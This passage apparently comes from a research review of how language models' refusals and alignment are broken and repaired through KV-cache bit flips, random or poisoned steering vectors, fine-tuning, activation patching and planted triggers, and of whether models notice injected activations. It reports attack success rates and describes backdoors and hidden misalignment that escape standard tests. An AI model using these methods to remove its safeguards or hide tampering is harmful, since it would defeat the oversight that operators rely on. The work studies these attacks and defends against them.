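Like the earlier study, this one assumes ideal bit targeting, meaning that the attacker can place the flip inside the shared block. Nobody had yet done this in hardware. Other researchers have demonstrated the remaining steps, which are detecting whether a prompt is in the cache and flipping some kinds of bits in GPU memory. The attack also needs a GPU with the right type of memory, no hardware partition between customers and no working error correction.

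Even this idealised attacker can't decide which answers go wrong or what the wrong answers will be. Yamamoto and Matsuura rate silent flips at 2.5 on a standard severity scale that runs to 10. The score rises to 5.3 if the attacker can also cause a collapse, because that would deny service to everyone who uses the prompt. Treating collapse as more severe seems right for an attacker with so little control.

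### Loss of safeguards with abilities intact

The same study tested a safeguard by sending borderline medical questions to a model whose system prompt told it to decline requests for medical advice. Of the 30 mantissa-bit flips, 11 led the model to decline as required and then make a medical claim anyway, such as that redness can indicate an infection that needs treatment. But all of these failures involved the same two questions and made up only 12 of 2,670 combinations, so flipping a random value in the cache is a poor way to defeat a rule.

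Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*The Rogue Scalpel*, 2025) tested whether a steering vector has to be malicious to weaken a model's refusal. They assumed someone who can add a vector to the residual stream at one layer, for every token. They tried 1,000 random directions, each on 100 harmful requests. They also tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which usually represent harmless concepts.

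*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examines developers who steer their own models for harmless reasons. Customers can prompt the steered model but can't change the steering vector. The researchers built one vector to make models more willing to comply, using 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply. They built another to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format, using 400 prompts with and without a request for that format. They then sent the models 400 harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a similar audit of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

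The table compares some of their results with those from the deliberately poisoned example texts of Aidakhmetov and colleagues. The baseline is the unsteered model, except in the last row, where it is the same model with a clean vector.

| Study | Model | Vector | Harmful requests answered: baseline | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Random | 0% | 17% |
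| Korznikov and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 0% | 10% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | SAE concept | 0% | 11% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Compliance | 2% | 38.5% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | JSON format | 0% | 11.5% |
| *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | Qwen 14B | "Self-Awareness" | 4% | 42% |
| Aidakhmetov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned "lower case" | 4% | 55% |

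On Llama 3 8B, each random vector was twice as long as a typical activation at that layer. A random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any given activation, so if the activation has length 1, the sum has length √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24. Its cosine similarity with the original is then 1/2.24, or about 0.45. The next layer therefore receives more of the random vector than of the model's own activation. With an edit this large, it is perhaps more surprising that the model still produced coherent text than that it sometimes failed to refuse.

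When Korznikov and colleagues compared SAE directions with random ones under the same conditions, on a single harmful request, the SAE directions succeeded 2 to 4 percentage points more often. The earlier SAE result came from a different model and layer than the random one, so it doesn't show that meaningful directions are safer. The most damaging SAE direction worked on 49 of the 100 requests, but it was labelled "brand identity", so a reviewer who read only the labels would have had no reason to reject it.

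Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so the jump from 2% to 38.5% in their study (4% to 36% elsewhere in the paper) is less accidental than it looks. Arditi and colleagues did roughly the same thing on purpose. The JSON vector is better evidence that harmless steering can weaken refusal, because its purpose is unrelated to safety.

These vectors did what the developer wanted. With the compliance vector, Gemma 7B refused 1% of harmless requests instead of 18%. With the JSON vector, Llama 2 7B produced valid JSON in 74% of cases instead of 61%. A developer who tested only for these benefits would have seen only improvement. The evidence that abilities survived is weaker for the random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent answers as safe, so the answers they counted as harmful must have been coherent, but a model can lose some of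 its abilities and still write coherently.

Xiong and colleagues explain the effect by how answers begin. They compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models assigned to each token, and found the largest differences in the first few. A refusal normally starts with an apology, and once a model has begun to apologise it tends to go on refusing. If steering makes it open with a bracket or "Sure" instead, it tends to go on to comply. This would explain why a vector for formatting can affect safety.

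They also tried to fix this by building a new vector from 50 harmless instructions with complying replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate for harmful requests fell from 36% to 5%, close to the 4% without steering, and the model still refused only 1% of harmless requests. So the model could be made more willing to help without that loss of safety.

### Poisoned vectors and a defense

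Deliberate poisoning had a larger effect than most of the accidents, through a change that is hard to see. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used 20 pairs of example texts for each vector and altered about 120 tokens in total, mostly by swapping words for near-synonyms such as "short" and "concise". Each vector was advertised as making the model answer in Spanish, French, lower case or bold. With clean vectors, the attack success rate was below 11% in seven of the eight combinations of model and effect, and 25% in the eighth, where the clean vector also barely produced its advertised effect. Poisoning raised the range to 20–55%.

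Tampering is hard to detect by reading the example texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked a language model to flag any text that looked harmful or tampered with, and it flagged only 17 of 960 poisoned texts. The tampering is much easier to detect in the resulting vector. Clean vectors were almost at right angles to the direction that suppresses refusal, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.10. For poisoned vectors, the average cosine similarity was between 0.22 and 0.59.

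As a defense, the user removes the refusal direction from the supplied vector before steering, with the same formula that removes it from activations. Suppose the cosine similarity between the supplied vector and the refusal-suppressing direction is 0.5. Then the component along that direction is half as long as the vector, and by Pythagoras the remainder has √(1 − 0.25), or about 87%, of the original length. The remainder includes nearly all of the part that produces Spanish or lower-case text.

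This removal closed about 82% of the gap between the poisoned and clean success rates on average, and changed the advertised effect by at most 9 percentage points. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows that users will reject any vector too closely aligned with refusal suppression. In the one combination they tested, this attacker kept at most 9% of the extra success from poisoning.

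This defense takes little compute and is fairly strong, but whoever uses it needs the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to compute the refusal direction. An attack that uses a different direction that also controls refusal might get past it. The experiments tested only attacks on the direction that the defense removes.

### Why many changes do little

When a program always picks the most probable token, a disturbance changes the text only if it changes which token ranks first. Suppose the leading token has a score of 5.0 and the runner-up 3.0. A disturbance that moves each score by up to 0.5 can't change the choice, but it easily could if the runner-up had 4.9. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that most of the answers that changed contained a near-tie like this.

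Changing one token may change everything after it, but there are often many ways to reach a correct answer. A question that asks for a river's name has few correct answers, but a function can have different variable names and still pass its tests, which is why about 98% of the changed code answers were still correct.

Weak steering can fail for a similar reason. Xiong and colleagues suggest treating the model as refusing when w·h, a score computed from the activation h, is above a threshold. Adding a steering vector αv to h changes this score by α(w·v). Suppose a harmful request scores 4 points above the threshold. The model still refuses if the vector lowers the score by 2.5, or if a cleverly worded prompt lowers it by 2. Together they lower it by 4.5, and the model answers.

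This is a simplification, but it fits the results of combining steering with automated attacks that rewrite prompts. On Llama 2 7B, one such attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Weaker prompt attacks also succeeded more often with steering. One went from 10% to 14% with the JSON vector and to 20% with the compliance vector, though the test used only 50 requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, simple prompt attacks raised the rate for the steered Qwen 14B from 42% to 80%. A vector that seems to have little effect on plain requests may therefore still use up much of the model's margin of safety.

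Random vectors are also typically nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, which limits their effect along it. In a space of n dimensions, a random vector of length one typically extends about 1/√n along any given direction. The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the figure is 1/64. Even the random vectors that were twice as long as the activation would typically have moved it along the refusal direction by only about 3% of the activation's length, and as often towards refusal as away from it. That seems too little to account for a success rate of 17%. The random vectors probably worked by disturbing the computation in general, but Korznikov and colleagues leave the mechanism to future research.

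Adding random vectors to a model's activations weakens refusal only within a limited range of strengths. On a single harmful request, Falcon 3 7B complied most often, at 4%, when the vectors were as long as a typical activation. Longer vectors led to less compliance because the text began to lose coherence. Llama 3 8B complied most often, at 8%, when the vectors were twice as long as a typical activation. Vectors added in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B had the most effect on refusal, and those added in late layers had much less.

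### Breaking a behaviour and choosing one

An attacker who only wants to break a model can use random vectors, because the model can fail in many ways and any of them will do. Producing a particular behaviour is harder. A random vector would be very unlikely to make a model recommend Mercedes, and Yan and colleagues' brand-promoting plugin needed vectors made for that purpose.

Removing refusal falls somewhere in between. It produces a specific behaviour, answering the request, but the model can already answer, so the attacker only has to stop it from declining. This is probably why random directions can work at all. On Llama 3 8B, 830 of the 1,000 random vectors got the model to answer at least five of the 100 harmful requests.

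Random vectors are still unreliable for anyone who wants an answer to one specific request. A vector that worked on one category of request was seldom much more likely than average to work on another. Korznikov and colleagues then combined vectors that had each succeeded on the same request. On the 99 other requests, the combined vectors succeeded about four times as often as random ones, averaged over the models. The rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4% for Falcon 3 7B but fell for Qwen 2.5 32B. An attacker who knows which random vectors work on one request can therefore combine them into something close to a targeted attack, though not on every model.

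The same holds for memory faults. A random flip in the KV cache spoils a few answers, and the attacker can't pick which ones. An attacker who chooses the bits carefully can do much more. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite work by Coalson and colleagues, who removed refusal from language models by flipping at most 25 bits of the weights in GPU memory. They also cite an attack called CacheTrap, which planted a hidden trigger by flipping one bit in the cache of a single request.

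The number of bits or tokens changed is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is, because much of the work is finding the right ones. People who run the model themselves can search for as long as they like. An attacker who only shares a GPU with the victim can't search the victim's copy this way, but if the victim is running an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same weights and search those instead. The attacker must still change the chosen bits in the victim's copy.

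## Is behaviour harder to restore than to remove?

An operator who notices tampering may still be at a disadvantage if restoring a behaviour takes more work than removing it. For refusal, the difficulty depends on the repair method. In experiments that changed activations at a few positions, refusal was harder to restore than to remove. However, a short round of further training often restores it, in some tests with a single example.

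### Swapping activations in both directions

Liu and colleagues got a model to release an answer it had been told to withhold. They also made the reverse change and compared the results. For each two-choice question, they wrote one prompt asking Qwen2.5-7B for the correct letter, A or B, and another telling it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and refuse. Both prompts had the same number of tokens, so every position in one run had a counterpart in the other.

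The researchers ran both prompts and saved the residual stream from each. They then used activation patching, which means they ran one prompt again and replaced its vectors at one or more positions in a chosen layer with those saved from the other run. Copying from the answering run into the refusing run tests whether the change makes the model answer, and copying the other way tests whether it restores refusal. They counted an output as an answer if it began with the correct letter and as a refusal if it contained wording such as "cannot" or "sorry", so some outputs counted as both.

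Changing the activations at only the last position before the reply, at layer 22 or 26, made the refusing model answer correctly every time, although half of these outputs also contained refusal wording. In the opposite direction, a change at one position never produced a refusal at any of the three layers tested, but it did stop correct answers in half the cases at layer 16 and in all cases at layer 26.

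The table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues copied more positions from the refusing run into the answering run.

| Final positions changed | Answered, layer 16 | Refused, layer 16 | Answered, layer 22 | Refused, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| 2 | 17% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 0% | 17% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With three positions, refusals rose from 0% to 84% at layer 16, but only to 17% at layer 22. Adding a fourth position completely undid the gain. Liu and colleagues attribute this to interference between positions, but they did not test every combination, so the result doesn't mean that changing more positions is always better. The last three positions hold formatting tokens that open the model's turn, not words from the question. Copying only the attention output or only the MLP output at these positions had no effect in either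 direction.

The asymmetry may have little to do with refusal. An answer here is one token long, while a refusal can take several, and the later tokens read keys and values from positions that the patch did not change. In one of two controls for this, the second prompt told the model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing. Changes at one position then switched Qwen's answer in both directions every time. They switched Llama 3.1 8B's answer to the correct letter in 83% of cases and to the wrong letter in 100%.

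The wrong letter is also a single token, so a second control used whole sentences that began with a letter. A change at one position restored the exact sentence with the correct letter in only 17% of cases, but restored the exact sentence with the wrong letter in every case. Longer outputs can evidently be hard to restore, but the harder direction in this control was the opposite of the one for refusal, so output length alone doesn't explain the refusal result.

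### Other models and more realistic requests

The pattern held in several other models. A change at one position always made Llama 3.1 8B release the answer, but restored refusal in only 17% of cases. Such changes also always made Mistral 7B and two Gemma 4 models release the answer, and never restored refusal. In Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, changes at one position did not alter the text in either direction, so an edit this small was no use to an attacker either. An asymmetry remained only in these models' scores for the two letters.

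Liu and colleagues also tried adding a steering vector, the average difference between the refusing and answering activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding it at half strength eliminated all correct answers, but refusals reached 84% only at double strength. Steering at layer 16 could make Llama and Mistral refuse, while the Gemma models stopped answering properly but never refused. Adding a direction whose removal ends refusal does not always bring refusal back.

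The two-choice task is artificial, and the model refuses because of an instruction in the prompt, whereas attackers usually want to remove a refusal that comes from training. A more realistic test used requests for speeches, discussion threads and blog posts, limited to the 66 of 108 on which the model's behaviour was stable enough to compare. Writing to the activations at layers 22 and 26 removed refusal in about 60% of cases and restored it in at most 2%. At layer 16, it removed refusal in 64% and restored it in 45%. Someone repairing a model would choose the layer where repair works best, so the layer 16 comparison seems fairer, and it shows a much smaller asymmetry than the two-choice task did.

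*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found that restoring refusal takes changes at several positions. It studied an attacker who can supply the opening words of the model's answer, which reduced refusals of harmful requests to 7% or less. Adding a direction associated with harmfulness to the activations at the first position of the answer raised refusals to 9%, and adding it throughout the first half raised them to 42%. When it was added in the second half, the refusal rate was only 6%, even at double strength.

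A control in the same experiment replaced the whole activation at the start of the answer with the average for either harmful or harmless prompts, and both replacements restored refusal every time. Refusal came back because the change disrupted the answer in progress, and the model fell back on refusing. Disruption is a less likely explanation for the 84% that Liu and colleagues reported, because their prompt asked the model to answer and gave it no reason to fall back on refusing.

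A different patching result seems to contradict the asymmetry, but it doesn't show that the patched model would go on to write a refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100 harmless examples, after which it often complied with harmful requests. They then copied the original model's activation into the trained model at one position of the final layer. This restored 96.9% of the original gap between the scores for first words that refuse and first words that comply. Only the conversion to token scores comes after the final layer, so a patch there will transfer almost any difference in the next token.

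### What a removal destroys

Behaviour can be harder to restore than to remove partly because removing it can erase the information needed to restore it. Suppose activations have two entries and a model refuses whenever the first is positive. A harmful prompt produces (2, 1) and a harmless one produces (−1, 1). An attacker who sets the first entry to zero turns both into (0, 1). A later edit based only on this vector must then treat both prompts the same way. Adding (2, 0), for example, produces (2, 1) in both cases, so the model also refuses the harmless prompt.

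Adding (−3, 0) instead would also make the model answer both prompts. The results, (−1, 1) and (−4, 1), would still differ, and subtracting (−3, 0) would restore the originals.

In real models, adding the same vector for every prompt also affects responses to harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse by adding the refusal direction, but the models then refused harmless instructions too. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of activation edits, uses a refusal vector of this kind as a comparison. The vector produced high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worsened performance on harmless ones, even though the researchers had chosen its strength to limit the damage.

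But the information may remain elsewhere, because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions separate at certain layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, most clearly in Llama's later layers. Earlier work also found them at different token positions.

In the example, a surviving record of harmfulness would be a third entry that is 1 for the harmful prompt and 0 for the harmless one. Setting the first entry to 0 leaves (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0). An operator can then restore the original values, 2 for the harmful prompt and −1 for the harmless one, by setting the first entry to three times the third, minus one. But the operator has to find this rule, and because the amount it adds depends on the prompt, no single steering vector can replace it.

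*HyperSafe* (2026) restores refusals in the system as a whole while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The method uses activations from a small set of prompts to work out how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) has changed a model, then builds a small classifier suited to that change. The classifier runs beside the model and routes harmful prompts to a refusal. On Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, while average accuracy on the models' tasks stayed within 1% of its previous level.

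### Do more states break a behaviour than produce it?

A more general argument for the attacker's advantage is that many changes to a model's activations will disrupt a behaviour but few will produce it correctly. This is why random steering vectors can weaken refusal but are no use for promoting a chosen brand. The same pattern appears in the one-position patches that stopped the model from answering but did not make it refuse.

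An operator repairing a model doesn't make changes at random. If a machine has 20 switches and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings is correct, guessing would take more than half a million attempts on average. If the machine displays how many switches are right, the operator can flip one at a time, keep the improvements and finish in at most 20 steps. Training is somewhat like this second case, because it calculates which small changes to the weights would bring the output closer to the examples.

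A disturbance can also move a model toward refusal. When an attacker had supplied the opening words of an answer, replacing an activation with an average from harmless prompts made the model refuse. The effect of a disturbance depends on what the model would otherwise do with that prompt. The counting argument is therefore a good guide to accidents and unskilled attacks, but not to how hard deliberate repair is.

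### The argument from elasticity

Developers first train a language model to predict huge quantities of text (pretraining). They then train it on a much smaller set of examples to be helpful and refuse harmful requests (alignment training). If alignment training changes the model only slightly, further training might easily undo it.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They use the fact that a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new training data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. Under their assumptions, when l is small,

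dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new training worsens the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a weak one joined to it end to end, so the same force stretches the weak one much further. They use the term "elasticity" for the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

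The theorem treats the model as the product of training on all three datasets together, so it accounts for their sizes but not the order in which they were used. This is a weakness when the theorem is applied to real models, because their most recent training can have a large effect even if it used little data. Ji and colleagues say their main theoretical limitation is a different assumption, about how the probabilities of the texts in each dataset are distributed.

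They also tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of training than to move it to a later one. They fine-tuned Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three stages. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and compared the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the examples. The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. The difference was sometimes substantial (0.227 against 0.323 for one pair) but elsewhere as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also doesn't directly measure how many examples or how much computing a change requires.

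In a second experiment, which is closer to an attack, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe conversation, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. The models with more of the desired training started out better but deteriorated faster at first, before levelling off. The initial drop was also steeper for larger models and for models with more pretraining. These models were small by the standards of late 2026, and Ji and colleagues did not follow the effect through a full course of pretraining and alignment.

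*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account. It proposes that the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the weights most, are the most likely to make a model revert to its pretrained behaviour. Avoiding troublesome examples may not be enough. Guo and colleagues used a different criterion, selecting the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and training on them still produced attack success rates above 52%.

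The evidence on repair by training does not support the idea that refusal is hard to restore. Elasticity plausibly explains why refusal is easy to remove, but it also predicts that restoring refusal should be hard, because the operator has to push the model away from its pretrained behaviour again.

### Restoring refusal by training

Several studies in 2026 damaged models' refusal and then fine-tuned the models. Each assumes that the person doing the repair controls the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained models on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, then tried to restore refusal by training on a single request with a refusal. Guo and colleagues also tried to restore refusal, but did the initial damage with harmless examples, as a developer might by accident. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*,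 removed the refusal direction from the weights and then trained the models on ordinary instructions, without trying to repair them.

| Study | Model | Damage | Later training | Harmful requests answered: original | Damaged | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 harmful examples | 1 refusal | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 100 harmful examples | 1 refusal | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
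| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 100 harmful examples | 1 refusal | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B with extra safety training | 100 harmless examples | 10 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 0% |
| Glass and colleagues | Average of five models | Refusal direction removed | General instructions, about 0.1% refusals | 10% | 94% | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation method to choose the single example from 256 candidates, then trained on it ten times. On Llama 2 7B, general refusals reduced the attack success rate from 95% to almost zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16%. In one test on that model, the repair took about a minute of GPU time. Its cost is in the same range as the attack's, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that weakened a commercial model with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20.

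The repair barely changed performance on database queries, mathematics, summaries and two general tests. None of these tasks resembles a harmless question on a sensitive subject, such as how a poison works, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the repaired models refuse too much.

Training on one example can restore a behaviour that took changes at three carefully chosen positions to restore through activations. A change to the weights affects the computation at every position and for every prompt, so it can have the broad effect that a patch at one position lacks. The change can also be simple. Zhang and colleagues found that 20 directions accounted for 92% of the weight change that a safety example calls for in Llama 3.1 8B, and that different general refusals pushed the weights in much the same way.

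Guo and colleagues give another reason to think the damage is shallow. When they made a damaged Llama model begin its reply with an apology, without changing its weights, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 35%. In a version with more safety training, the rate fell from 60% to 2%. The apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to refuse.

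Knowledge did not return in the same way. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had fallen from 66% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fifty safety examples restored refusal but raised the MMLU score by only two points, so an operator who measured only refusal would have thought the model was repaired. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the examples taught refusal and not the subjects in the test. Still, elasticity would imply that abilities from pretraining are the hardest to remove, and here they were badly damaged.

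### Recovery by another route

Glass and colleagues suppressed refusal in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues introduced or a milder version of it. Fine-tuning the edited models on general instructions then restored much of their refusal as a side effect. The average refusal rate rose from 6% to 61%. Rates after fine-tuning ranged from 45% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for Qwen3 14B. The same fine-tuning hardly changed the refusal rates of most unedited models, so it didn't just make every model refuse more.

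When Glass and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a second model scores them, the edit's effect remained almost unchanged, with an average refusal rate of only 7%. The scoring favoured refusals of harmful requests, but the model wasn't shown any examples of them. The two kinds of training also used different data, so the researchers don't attribute the difference to the method. They think recovery depends on how strongly the training happens to counteract the edit.

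That would explain their results for a second edit, which cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. Fine-tuning on the same general instructions, which contained little that specifically rewarded long answers, raised the average only to 69. The three Llama models' answers stayed as short as they were before fine-tuning or became shorter, but SOLAR 10.7B's returned to their original length, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

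Surprisingly, fine-tuning left the edit almost entirely in place. It reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of the 20 runs, even where the behaviour had come back completely. In terms of the two-number example, the first coordinate was still missing, and the model had learned to refuse without it. Glass and colleagues did not trace how the model did this. They suspect that removing the same direction again would no longer stop the model from refusing, but they did not test this.

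An operator therefore can't judge a repair by checking whether the original edit is still there, since a model may behave well with the edit still in its weights. People who download a model with its refusals removed and fine-tune it may also unintentionally restore some of those refusals.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

Researchers have also broken and repaired behaviours other than refusal. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also begins to behave badly elsewhere, for example by recommending crimes to someone who needs money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it showed this effect, and then trained it on good examples.

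Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The repair used far fewer examples than the damage had, although the researchers did not look for the fewest examples that would have caused the damage.

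Steering could also both cause misalignment and suppress it. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that was most active in text by morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions in four open-weight models. Adding a single direction produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and steering could also bring misaligned models close to their normal rates of misaligned answers.

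This symmetry makes sense given what each behaviour requires. A model should refuse some requests and answer others, so an operator can't restore good refusals by pushing every activation the same way. But a model should never recommend a bank robbery, so a constant push away from villainy can be right for every prompt, and the repair doesn't need to recover any information about the prompt.

### How complete are these repairs?

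Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment, and some of the bad behaviours they measured had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading without removing the underlying tendency to write insecure code.

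Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that serious misalignment can remain after training that appears to remove it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests for emergent misalignment. But when a prompt included features of the original training data, such as a request to format the answer as a string of Python code, the models again gave misaligned answers, including on subjects unrelated to programming.

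A related experiment shows roughly how much misalignment can stay hidden. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversation, fewer than 1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the questions included instructions to format the answer as code, 22% were. The experiment tested mixing good and bad data rather than repairing a model afterwards, but in either case the problem would not have shown up on the standard questions.

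Repair can sometimes remove hidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to answer harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared. Their single refusal cut the success rate with the trigger from 93% to zero in Llama and to 11% in Qwen, about where Qwen had started. They could check this because they knew which trigger to test. An operator facing an unknown attacker wouldn't know the trigger, and may find it easier to repair the model than to confirm that the repair worked.

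### Where the asymmetry holds

The claim that behaviour is harder to restore than to remove is strongest for small edits to activations, and for behaviours like refusal that must depend on the prompt. In these cases, removal can discard information that the repair needs, and a patch at one position failed to restore refusal in most of the models tested. The claim is weak for repair by training, because refusal returned after one to 50 suitable examples in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and emergent misalignment largely disappeared after about 140. These experiments give no evidence that lost knowledge would return with so little training.

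If the trusted copy of the weights is clean, an operator can roll back by running the prompts through it again, and doesn't need to reconstruct anything from the damaged state. Rollback is therefore no harder however many broken states there are, however shallow the alignment training was and whatever trigger the attacker planted.

Repair therefore matters mainly to operators who have no suitable copy. A company may have downloaded a model that somebody had already altered, or fine-tuned its own model on a dataset that turned out to be poisoned. In the second case, it could go back to the version before fine-tuning but would lose whatever the model had learned from the good examples. When the attacker runs the model, an easy repair doesn't help the developer, because the attacker has no reason to carry it out.

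## Can a model notice or resist interference with its own activations?

Rollback depends on someone noticing the tampering, and the model itself might provide a warning. "Noticing" here means only that the model's answers depend on whether somebody has edited its activations. A warning could help people whose model somebody else is altering, but it is useless against people who edit their own copy, because they can ignore it.

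### Reports of injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published in October 2025, that tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can report edits to their activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a steering vector for the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to the residual stream, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

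A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors did not make the models answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing the models to agree.

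The model still did not report most injections, including some that visibly changed its text. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to produce any reports, and even then produced them in only 9 of 100 trials.

Customers also don't normally ask a model about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. A 20% false positive rate makes these answers not much use to an operator, and only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

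An attacker with write access may also be able to interfere with the model's ability to notice tampering. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional.

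### Replications on open models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers at the best layer and 4% at the worst. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32% and 4%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but they had only 80 trials without an injection combined.

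Neither model named the injected concept in more than 14% of answers, and their wrong guesses had little to do with it. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify what it is.

The framing of the questions also produced some of the yes answers. At the layer where Qwen reported the most injections, and at the highest strength, it also said in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real question, so some of the detection was genuine, but the 54% probably overstates it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that process images as well as text. Among those that could follow the control prompt, only Gemma 3 27B named injected concepts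 more often than steering alone would explain.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can tell an edit to their activations from a strange prompt. In some trials, the researchers left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A report that something is unusual could still be of some use to an operator, even if the model can't identify the cause, but any customer could trigger one with an odd prompt.

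A model's activations may show interference more clearly than its answers do. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it computed the KV cache for the first part of a conversation. They then removed the steering vector and asked the model about it, so any effect had to come through the cached keys and values, as it would with a tampered cache block. The injection raised the probability of a yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

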